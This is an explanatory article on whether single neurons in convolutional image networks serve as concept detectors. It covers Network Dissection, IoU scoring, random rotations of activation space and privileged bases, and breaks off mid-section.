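# Single neurons as a baseline for interpreting convolutional networks

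## Neurons, directions and bases in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer of an image classifier gives a probability for each possible class. The input and output numbers have a plain meaning because, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) points out, the inputs are colour values for pixels and the outputs are class probabilities. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in between. Training sets the weights that produce them, and researchers have to work out afterwards what, if anything, each one stands for.

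A common way to interpret a convolutional network is to examine a layer's outputs, called neurons, one at a time. A researcher picks a neuron, looks at the images that make its value large, and names it after what those images share, such as wheels or fur. A layer's outputs at one place in the image form a vector, and examining single neurons means reading that vector along its coordinate axes. This is an easily overlooked choice, since the vector can also be read along any other direction in the same space.

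### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer receives a grid with several numbers at each position. For the first layer, the grid is the image, and the numbers are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The layer slides a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies each of a filter's weights by the number under it and adds up the products across the window and all input channels.

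Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* works through an example with two 3 by 3 input channels and a filter with a 2 by 2 window. In the top left corner, one input channel contributes 19 to the sum and the other 37, so the filter's output there is 56. The window fits in three other places, where the outputs are 72, 104 and 120. The textbook then adds a second and a third filter, which give 76 and 96 in the top left corner, so the layer's output there is now three numbers, (56, 76, 96).

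Each filter produces one number per position, and the map of those numbers over the grid is an output channel. A layer with D filters therefore has D output channels. A filter's weights are the same at every position, so a channel measures the same thing across the whole image.

Most convolutional networks then apply a simple nonlinear function to each of these numbers separately. This is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so no channel has a negative value afterwards. Some networks use a different function. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) notes that EfficientNet, for example, uses one that lets negative values through.

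A convolutional layer's full output is a grid of height H and width W, with D channel values at each position. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas call the vector of D values at one position a *patch embedding*, because each position corresponds to a patch of the input image. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, D is 512. With a 7 by 7 grid, the layer's output for one image is 49 patch embeddings, or 25,088 numbers.

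Patch embeddings from every position and every image lie in the same D-dimensional space, the layer's *activation space*. A thousand images with 49 positions each give 49,000 points in it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) instead averages each channel over all positions, which leaves one vector per image. Averaging is convenient when people judge whole images, but it discards the location of whatever made the channel respond, so tests of where a concept lies in an image need the patch embeddings.

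### Channels and neurons

The word "neuron" has two uses in this field. In the stricter use, each cell of the block is a separate neuron. Stanford University's *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a layer's neurons this way, as arranged in width, height and depth. *Feature Visualization* (2017) also distinguishes a neuron (one channel at one position) from the whole channel. The layer above has 25,088 neurons in this sense.

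Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* uses "neuron" more widely, for a filter together with the map it produces, and notes that researchers disagree about the term and that some prefer "channel". The argument for the wider use is that all 49 cells of a channel apply the same filter to different parts of the image, so a concept that describes one cell should describe the others too. Researchers who attach concepts to neurons in convolutional networks generally follow the wider use. They count 512 neurons in this layer, one per channel, and measure each one's activation at every position.

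### Directions, bases and rotations

A *direction* is a vector of length 1 in activation space. To read a patch embedding x along a direction w, one takes their inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

w·x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_D x_D

The result is a weighted sum of the channel values, with the entries of w as the weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) likewise defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, and counts a single neuron as a special case.

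Reading neuron i is the same operation as reading along the axis vector e_i, which has a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else. In the inner product of e_i with x, every term except the i-th is zero, so e_i·x = x_i. For the corner with the values (56, 76, 96), the inner product with e_2 = (0, 1, 0) is 76, the value in the second channel.

The D axis vectors form the *natural basis* of the activation space. A basis is a set of D vectors from which one can build every vector in the space as a weighted sum in exactly one way. There are infinitely many bases. If the vectors of a new basis all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, one can reach it from the natural basis by a *rotation* (a rigid turn about the origin), sometimes combined with a mirror reflection.

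A rotation preserves all the information in the patch embeddings. The distances between embeddings stay the same, and the inverse rotation recovers the original channel values. Only the individual coordinates change, but interpreting neurons means interpreting those coordinates. Two bases can therefore hold the same information while one is much easier to describe in words. The change of basis also takes little compute, because it is a 1×1 convolution, which forms weighted sums of the channels at each position without mixing positions.

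In an early paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wrote the usual procedure for inspecting a neuron as a search for the images that maximize the inner product of a layer's activations with e_i, the basis vector for unit i. They then replaced e_i with an arbitrary vector v, for which the formula works equally well. They remarked that anyone who inspects only individual units implicitly assumes that those units form a "distinguished basis" for extracting meaning.

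The way a network learns does not obviously justify the assumption. Training adjusts all the channels of a layer together to improve the final prediction. Dive into Deep Learning therefore warns against matching a single channel with an edge detector, since edge detection may correspond only to some direction in channel space. Many researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, the broader idea that networks encode concepts as directions, but the hypothesis does not specify which directions. In a layer with 512 channels, the neurons provide 512 candidates out of infinitely many.

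### Concept detectors

An inner product is a number on a continuous scale, whereas the question of whether a patch shows a wheel calls for a yes or a no. A *concept detector* is a direction w together with a threshold b. It fires on a patch, which means that it marks the concept as present, when

w·x > b

The points where w·x equals b form a flat boundary through activation space (a line if there are two channels, a hyperplane if there are more), and w points towards the side on which the detector fires. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) applies this rule at each position of the grid to produce a mask over the image that marks where the concept appears. The 2025 paper has a graded version, which passes w·x − b through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The sigmoid equals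 one half where w·x equals b, so thresholding it at one half gives the same decisions.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change any decision, so we can use whole numbers, which are often easier for hand calculation than a vector of length 1. The concept's name is a separate choice and can come from a person who looks at the patches, or from a procedure such as Network Dissection, which compares a detector's masks with images in which people have labelled the concepts.

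A two-channel layer is enough to show how the choice of direction matters. Suppose patches of three concepts, A, B and C, occur in equal numbers, and all patches of a concept have the same embedding.

| Concept | Patch embedding | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Along (1, −1) | Along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| C | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

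With a threshold of 2, neuron 1 fires on both A and C, and half of the patches it selects belong to each. No threshold can separate A from C, because they have the same value on this neuron. Likewise, no threshold on neuron 2 can separate B from C.

The direction (1, −1) subtracts the second channel from the first. With a threshold of 1 it fires on A alone, since A gives 2, C gives 0 and B gives −2. The direction (1, 1) adds the channels, and with a threshold of 5 it fires on C alone. Dividing each vector and its threshold by √2 makes them unit vectors, which are directions in the strict sense, and doesn't change the decisions. The two vectors are perpendicular, and together they form the natural basis rotated by 45 degrees.

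Neuron 2 is enough to identify A, because A is the only concept on which its value is low. A detector with w = (0, −1) and b = −2 would pick A out correctly. But researchers usually name a neuron after the patches that give it a high value, so they don't use this information. C ties with A on one neuron and with B on the other, so no single neuron can isolate it by high or low values, but any direction strictly between the two axes can.

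B needs its own direction, (−1, 1), with a threshold of 1. That makes three detectors in a two-dimensional space, where a basis has only two vectors. A set of concept detectors therefore need not be a basis, and its directions need not be at right angles to each other.

The example favours combinations of neurons because of where its points lie. If A were at (3, 0) and B at (0, 3), with C left out, each neuron with a threshold of 2 would isolate one concept perfectly. The direction (1, 1) would give 3 for both concepts and could not tell them apart. Whether the axes are a good place to look for concepts therefore depends on where a trained network puts its patches.

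### Neurons as a baseline

To judge a method for finding concept detectors, researchers need a *baseline*, a simple reference method scored on the same data and by the same measures. Without one, a score is hard to interpret, because detectors that are right most of the time may be better or worse than the network's individual neurons.

Neurons suit this role because every network already has them. Their directions need no fitting or tuning, so two laboratories that download the same trained network start from the same 512 axis vectors. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) use the natural basis as a baseline by setting each w_i equal to e_i and evaluating it in the same way as the basis their method learns. In their later paper, they score the natural basis alongside two classical techniques that derive directions from the activations, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix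 factorisation (NMF).

The baseline depends partly on data, because a neuron supplies a direction but no threshold. The 2023 comparison sets each neuron's threshold so that only the highest 0.5% of its values over a large set of images exceed it. A neuron's score as a detector therefore depends on this rule as well as on its direction. A different threshold would change which patches the neuron fires on, though in the two-channel example no threshold would have made neuron 1 a good detector.

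Neurons are also a meaningful baseline because a method that can return any direction could in principle return the neuron axes. If its detectors score lower than the neurons, either its search has failed or it has optimised something the score does not measure. When they score higher, the gap is a rough measure of how much the fitting has helped.

The comparison tests whether single neurons are good concept detectors, and whether directions that an algorithm learns from the activations are better ones. A detector can be good in several ways. It may fire only on patches that contain its concept, or respond to one kind of thing even if no label exists for it. People may be able to recognise what its patches have in common. Its masks may follow the outline of the concept closely, and its direction may strongly affect the network's predictions. A set of directions can do well on one of these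 criteria and badly on another.

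## How a neuron comes to be read as a concept detector

When most of the images that activate a neuron most strongly show lamps, researchers call the neuron a "lamp detector". They are inferring its general behaviour from a few selected images. At first they did this by eye, but since 2017 they have often used an automatic procedure.

### Object detectors in a scene network

Much of the early evidence came from a network that had learned to recognise scenes. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with the same architecture. One had learned to sort 1.3 million images into 1,000 object categories. The other had learned, without any object labels, to sort 2.4 million images into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

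The scene network nevertheless depended on objects. From images that it classified correctly, the researchers repeatedly removed whichever labelled object lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was among the last objects left in 87% of bedroom images, and the wall in only 28%.

To test whether single neurons detected such objects, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each neuron, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, cut down to the regions where the neuron responded. The worker named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. The neuron's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. In each layer, about 60% of the neurons had a precision above 75%.

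The scene network's last convolutional stage has 256 neurons. Fifteen of them detected buildings, nine detected people, and six each detected a particular type of lamp. The number of neurons that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). This made it plausible that training had produced the detectors because the task required them, although 115 neurons in the layer detected no object.

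The workers also judged only images for which the neuron had high values. They could tell whether those images showed lamps, but not whether the neuron missed most other lamps or also responded to other things. If it often does either, "object detector" is a doubtful name for it. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) later examined this question.

### The Network Dissection procedure

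Human labelling is slow for networks with thousands of neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced human labellers with a labelled image set and a fixed rule.

The image set, Broden (short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), merges five collections and covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

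For each neuron, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's value at every position.
2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the labels, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. The pixels that reach the threshold form the neuron's mask.
4. Compare the masks with the labelled regions of every concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU).
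5. Assign the concept with the highest IoU, and count the neuron as a detector of it if the score is above 0.04.

IoU measures how far two regions coincide. It is the number of pixels that lie in both regions, divided by the number that lie in at least one of them:

IoU = |mask ∩ concept| / |mask ∪ concept|

Intersection over union is 0 if the two regions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. Network Dissection adds up the overlaps and the unions over all images, then divides the total overlap by the total union. It leaves out images that have no label of the concept's category, since their annotators may never have looked for the concept.

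Suppose there are only two images, and a lamp appears in one of them.

| | Pixels in mask | Lamp pixels | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| Image 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 6 | 18 |

The IoU for "lamp" is 6/18, or 0.33. Suppose also that tables cover 30 pixels of the first image and 20 of the second, and that the mask overlaps them by 2 and 3 pixels. The unions are then 36 and 21 pixels, and the IoU for "table" is 5/57, or 0.09. Both scores are above 0.04, but the neuron gets the label "lamp" because "lamp" has the higher score.

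### How many neurons get a label

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, the number of different concepts its neurons detect, so six neurons that detect lamps count as one. Bau and colleagues also use this number to test whether the neuron axes are special, by comparing them with rotated axes.

Among standard image classifiers, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on objects. The order of the architectures partly reflects layer size, since a layer with more neurons has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) divided the number of unique detectors by the number of neurons in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, VGG came first. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer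 from 256 to 768 neurons also greatly increased the number of concepts detected, but widening it further to 2,048 added few.

In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominate the first two layers, and object and part detectors are more common in the fifth. The labels also depend on what a network was trained to do. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to add colour to greyscale images.

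Human raters checked Network Dissection's labels for neurons in an AlexNet trained on scenes. They first identified which neurons had a valid description written by a person. For each of those neurons, they then looked at 15 highly activating patches and judged whether a phrase, either a human description or the Network Dissection label, described most of them.

| Layer | Neurons | Neurons with a valid human description | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
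|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 91% | 71% |

The third column counts neurons that people could describe, which is a different test from an IoU above 0.04. The automatic labels did best in the last layer, where they came within 20 percentage points of the human labels, and worst in the first, for which Broden has few suitable words. Some disagreements were about the kind of concept. For example, the procedure labeled one neuron "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

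An approval rate of 71% makes the labels useful as a first guess. But these raters, like the workers in 2014, saw only top activations, so they could not notice errors at lower activations.

### What the conclusion assumes

Suppose Network Dissection gives a neuron the label "lamp". Concluding that the neuron detects lamps requires four assumptions: that its highest activations represent its whole response, that Broden has a label for whatever it responds to, that the label with the highest IoU is a good description, and that an IoU of 0.04 is high enough to show this. Researchers have since tested all four, and none holds in general.

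### Lower activations

Most of a neuron's effect on the network comes from images outside its top activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images with the highest activation accounted for about 1.5% of the total change, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. A highly activating image therefore has several times the effect of an average one, but there are too few of them to account for most of the total.

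Labeling a neuron from its top images is less of a problem when lower activations are weaker responses to the same concept, as they are for some neurons. Neuron 140 in the last convolutional stage, for example, responds mostly to birds, with different kinds of bird at different activation levels. Neuron 136, however, has its highest activations on snow and skiing and lower ones on dogs and similar animals, so a label based on its top images leaves out the animals.

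In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) looked for such cases systematically in the last layer of a ResNet18. They divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a separate label for each. One neuron responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

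A manual inspection of 128 neurons found that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range of activations. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found this for 31% when considering only the highest activations. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison is rough because the judgement is subjective and five labels give more chances of a mismatch than one.

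Activations close to zero probably carry no particular concept, though, which is a good reason to ignore them. For 93% of neurons, the lowest range got a catch-all label such as "black OR blue OR grey", the same kind of label the search returned for untrained networks. Such labels almost never appeared in the three highest ranges, which cover far more than the top 0.5%.

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe the whole range of activations with one formula. A *linear explanation* predicts a neuron's activation from a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, where dog and cat are the probabilities that the image contains each animal. They tested these formulas on new images by measuring the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38 for the best version of their method and 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels. A correlation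 of 0.12 means the label accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the neuron's activation. This test is hard for Network Dissection, which aims to explain only the highest activations, but a person who reads "lamp detector" will probably expect the label to predict the neuron's activation better than that.

### Concepts outside the label set

Network Dissection can only label a neuron with a concept from the Broden image set. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept people would recognise but Broden lacks. Such a neuron may also get a label that is close but wrong.

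Mu and Andreas extended the vocabulary by combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron, for example, fits "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" better than it fits any single concept. Their procedure starts with single concepts, adds one concept at a time, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognize scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

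The longer formulas corrected some labels. Network Dissection had called neuron 106 a bullring detector, with an IoU of 0.05. A formula that also included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields reached 0.17, and the neuron in fact responded to sports fields in general. Judging by the images, another neuron responded to vertical rails. Broden has no label for these, so the neuron got a formula of seemingly unrelated concepts, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

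However, the higher scores of longer formulas are partly automatic. A search over formulas of up to ten concepts also includes all the single-concept formulas, so its best possible score can't be lower than theirs. For this reason, La Rosa and colleagues warn against judging formulas by IoU alone.

The ten-formula shortcut can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. They found that when labelled concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the earlier search were not the best available.

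*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a method that replaces the fixed set of human labels with concept masks generated by a model, so a user can add a missing concept and run the search again. Someone still has to think of the missing concept, such as "vertical rails", and the result depends on how well the model can find it.

### The best match and a good match

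Some concept always has the highest IoU, even if none fits well. When La Rosa and colleagues applied Network Dissection to the last layer of their ResNet18, the mean IoU was 0.05. On average, only 14% of a neuron's mask lay on its assigned concept. The best matches are much better but still far from perfect. In ResNet-152, the neuron that best matches the concept "train" has an IoU of 0.29.

IoU itself is a reasonable way to choose between labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets. It is active on two images of dogs and one of a cat, and inactive on images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three active images, but "animal" also fits the three inactive ones, so its IoU is lower. The scores are 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

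Two tests evaluate 18 measures of label quality. One test deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A useful measure should fall in both cases. IoU fell for 94% of neurons when labels were missing and for almost all neurons when there were extra ones.

Marking extra images as fitting the label never lowered the share of images activating the neuron that fit the label. This share is the label's precision, although Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call it recall because they treat the neuron's activity as the thing to predict. Raters estimate this share when they look at a neuron's top images, so their high approval doesn't rule out a label that is much too broad.

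A fairer human test has to include images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all. This is expensive because most concepts are rare, so a random sample may not contain any examples. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking one label against a full image set, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. They reduced the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the images most likely to affect the result and using a statistical model to allow for rater errors. Linear explanations did best overall, ahead of several methods that use language models to write the labels.

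In 2026, several groups tested labels on images that had played no part in choosing them:

- Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, examined a ResNet-18 neuron whose top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron's activation rate was 0.98 for the coat but only 0.26 for the beards.
- *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports a test with Google Images on 64 neurons from a dense layer, which has no spatial map. Of these, 32 responded to at least 80% of the images found for their label. One of them responded to 95% of snowy mountains, but also to 53% of other images.
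- *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) proposes using an image generator to make pictures of the label. It then measures how well the neuron's activation separates them from unrelated pictures, because a high average activation could come from a neuron that responds to almost everything.

These tests can expose a wrong label, but a label that passes may still be incomplete. The pet neuron would respond to every generated picture of a dog, so "dog" would pass easily if the unrelated pictures included few cats. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that tests with generated images are generally biased towards narrow labels in this way.

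### The 0.04 threshold

Bau and colleagues found that changing the IoU threshold alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it does not show that a particular neuron with an IoU just above 0.04 detects its concept.

In the two-image example, the mask and the lamp cover 12 pixels each. If they shared only one pixel, the union would be 23 pixels and the IoU 0.043. The neuron would count as a lamp detector although 11 of the 12 pixels in its mask lay outside the lamp.

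An IoU of 0.04 can still be well above chance. If a mask and a concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels and are unrelated, their expected IoU is about 0.0025, so 0.04 is 16 times as high. A neuron that passes with such a score probably has some connection with its concept, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it detects the concept.

Sampling error matters too when scores are this low. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a measured score can be from its true value. For IoU, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every one of K concepts is at most

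√( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of independent examples on which the neuron fires or the concept is present. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, keeping the error below 0.02 takes about 13,500 such examples. Broden has an average of 491 images for an object label and 38 for a scene label, and neighbouring pixels in an image are not independent. The formula gives a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. But for rare concepts, it offers little assurance that a measured score of 0.04 is really above zero.

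The threshold can also be too strict, because a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can't overlap much of a large concept. If a concept covers 12.5% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.5/12.5, or 0.04, so a neuron would fail on any larger concept even if its mask lay entirely within it. This particularly affects colours. Broden gives every pixel one of 11 colour names, so an average colour covers 9% of the pixels, and even a perfectly precise detector could score only about 0.055.

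Larger masks can have a high IoU by chance. If a mask and a label each cover half of the pixels and are unrelated, their expected IoU is about 0.33. In La Rosa and colleagues' study, the lowest activation range had the highest mean IoU, 0.27, and almost all of its labels were catch-all colours. An IoU score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how large the mask and the concept are.

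## Whether the neuron axes are special among all directions

People can find an acceptable label for many neurons, but that alone doesn't make the neuron axes special, because other directions in the same layer might be just as easy to label. The statement that neurons are good concept detectors could mean any of these:

- Some neurons respond to a recognisable concept.
- Neurons respond to recognisable concepts more often than random directions do.
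- Neurons respond to recognisable concepts more reliably than any other set of directions.

Human labels for AlexNet's neurons already support the weakest claim, that people can interpret some individual neurons. The strongest claim, that no other directions match concepts better, is false in general, since algorithms have found rotations that match labelled concepts better than the neurons do. Comparing neurons with random directions tests whether training gives the neuron axes a special role. If it doesn't, a researcher could learn just as much by naming random mixtures of channels.

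### Random directions judged by eye

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions. They took the images from a set that the network had not seen in training.

They first tested a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They repeated the test on AlexNet with photographs, and the top images for a random direction again seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. They concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

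The evidence for this was a few rows of pictures, which the researchers described themselves. They did not count how many directions of each kind were interpretable. They described one neuron as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" and one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". Descriptions like these fit so many digits that one could be written for almost any row of images.

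### Counting detectors after a rotation

Four years later, Network Dissection replaced the visual judgement with a count of matched concepts. Zhou and colleagues started from two hypotheses. The first was that interpretability is a general property of the layer, so a typical direction should match a concept about as often as a neuron does. Rotating the axes would then change which concepts are matched but not how many. The second was that training lines concepts up with individual neurons, so a rotation should reduce the number of matched concepts.

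"Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations" tests the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. It draws a random rotation Q, with every rotation equally likely, by filling a 256 by 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and then making its columns perpendicular and of length 1. It then applies Q to the layer's output f(x) and runs Network Dissection on the 256 new coordinates as if they were neurons.

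The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original one. Zhou and colleagues also tried partial rotations, Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. A rotation in many dimensions consists of turns in separate planes, and Q^α multiplies the angle of each turn by α. If Q turns a plane by 60 degrees, Q^0.5 turns it by 30. The number of detectors fell as α increased. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scene classes and one on objects. Both lost detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

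The rotation did not make the layer less useful for classification. If g is the part of the network above the layer, the original prediction is g(f(x)). A network that receives the rotated output r = Qf(x) can make the same prediction by computing g(Qᵀr), because Qᵀ reverses the rotation.

Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network could learn to use the rotated values without this built-in correction. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original values and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. A layer can therefore lose most of its detectors and still be almost as useful for classification.

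A random direction does badly if some neurons do match concepts, because it dilutes their values. The squares of a unit vector's entries add up to 1, so in 256 dimensions a typical entry has a magnitude of about 1/16. A random direction therefore takes about a sixteenth of a good lamp neuron's value and mixes it with small amounts of 255 other channels. This also makes beating random directions a weak test of neurons, since a few carefully chosen mixtures could still be better than any neuron.

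### Why the two results differ

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images with the highest activation along each direction, whereas an IoU mask score falls when a detector fires outside its concept or misses examples of it.

Zhou and colleagues show a case where the two methods give different results. One direction in the rotated layer looked like a very consistent head detector in its top images, but its IoU over the full image set was lower than that of the best single neuron for heads. They could have called it as good as the neuron if they had looked only at the top images.

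Coherent top images may be easy to get in any layer that puts similar images close together. In the two-channel layer with concepts A, B and C, the direction (2, 1) gives A, B and C values of 7, 5 and 9, so its top patches are all C. Almost any other direction also has a single concept at the top, unless two concepts tie, as A and C do on neuron 1. In a real network, the images of each concept spread out and overlap with those of other concepts, so other concepts appear further down the ranking.

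The two studies also used different layers and, for MNIST, very different images, so the scoring may not explain the whole disagreement. But the count is the stronger evidence because it applies one fixed rule to both kinds of direction and covers far more images. It supports the claim that neurons match labelled concepts much more often than random directions do, at least in AlexNet.

The size of the advantage may depend on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel during training, AlexNet had far fewer detectors even though its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate more easily during training, but they did not test this directly. Batch normalisation doesn't always leave few detectors, since ResNet also uses it and had the most unique detectors of the standard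 architectures.

### What ReLU does to a rotation

The architecture itself gives a reason to expect something special about the neuron axes. In a network with no nonlinear functions, two successive layers compute W_2W_1x, where W_1 and W_2 are their weights. Rotating the first layer's output by a matrix R makes no difference if the second layer includes the inverse rotation:

(W_2R⁻¹)(RW_1)x = W_2W_1x

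Training such a network has no reason to prefer one rotation to another, so a single neuron could stand for anything.

ReLU changes this because it acts on each coordinate separately. Consider a rotation by about 53 degrees in a layer with two channels:

R(x_1, x_2) = (0.6x_1 − 0.8x_2, 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2)

Suppose the channel values before the ReLU are (5, −5). The result depends on which operation comes first:

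| Order | Start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then rotation | (5, −5) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Rotation, then ReLU | (5, −5) | (7, 1) | (7, 1) |

In the first row, ReLU removes the −5. In the second row, both values are positive, so ReLU removes nothing, and rotating (7, 1) back would recover (5, −5). The two layers therefore pass on different information, and a later layer can't undo the difference by reversing the rotation. The only changes of basis that commute with ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each neuron by a positive number, both of which keep the same set of axes.

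*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term *privileged basis* for a basis that encourages features to line up with its axes. It contrasts this with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. No function acts on their individual coordinates, so there is no reason to inspect them one by one. Researchers instead look for meaningful directions, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

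A privileged axis does not have to represent a single concept. ReLU makes the neuron axes privileged by cutting off negative values along them, but it doesn't limit what can make a value positive. A neuron whose weights produce positive values for both wheels and dog faces would pass both on. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives examples of features that don't line up with the axes of a privileged basis, which can happen when a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

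### Rotating a layer before its ReLU

The vector example shows that a rotation before the ReLU changes what a layer computes, but not how much this matters in a trained network. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, measured the effect on a small convolutional network that had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. They randomly rotated the first layer's values before the ReLU, froze that layer, and retrained all the later ones. They then did the same with the second layer, and so on through the network.

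Rotation raised the error substantially even after retraining, and rotating more layers raised it further. The error was about as high as in a network whose frozen layers had random weights, so rotating the layers was roughly as harmful as not training them at all. Rotating just one layer also raised the error, with the largest increases for later layers.

Zhou and colleagues found almost no loss after retraining because they rotated the values after the ReLU, and the next layer began by forming weighted sums, which can absorb the inverse rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated the values before the ReLU, which then set different values to zero than it did in the original network.

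This result shows that a trained layer depends on its own axes. The frozen layers could not adapt to the rotation, so the result doesn't show that the network could only have worked with those axes. A network trained from different starting weights might end up with other axes and perform just as well.

### Axes shared between networks

Researchers can test whether the neuron axes are special by training several networks and comparing their neurons. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues paired neurons from networks trained from different random weights. Some neurons had a close counterpart in the other network. In other cases, a group of neurons in one network spanned the same low-dimensional space as a group in the other, although the individual neurons differed.

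Brown and colleagues measured the match for a whole layer. If X_i is the activation of neuron i in one network, and Y_j that of neuron j in another, they looked for the ordering p of the second network's neurons that gives the highest total covariance:

max_p Σ_i Cov(X_i, Y_p(i))

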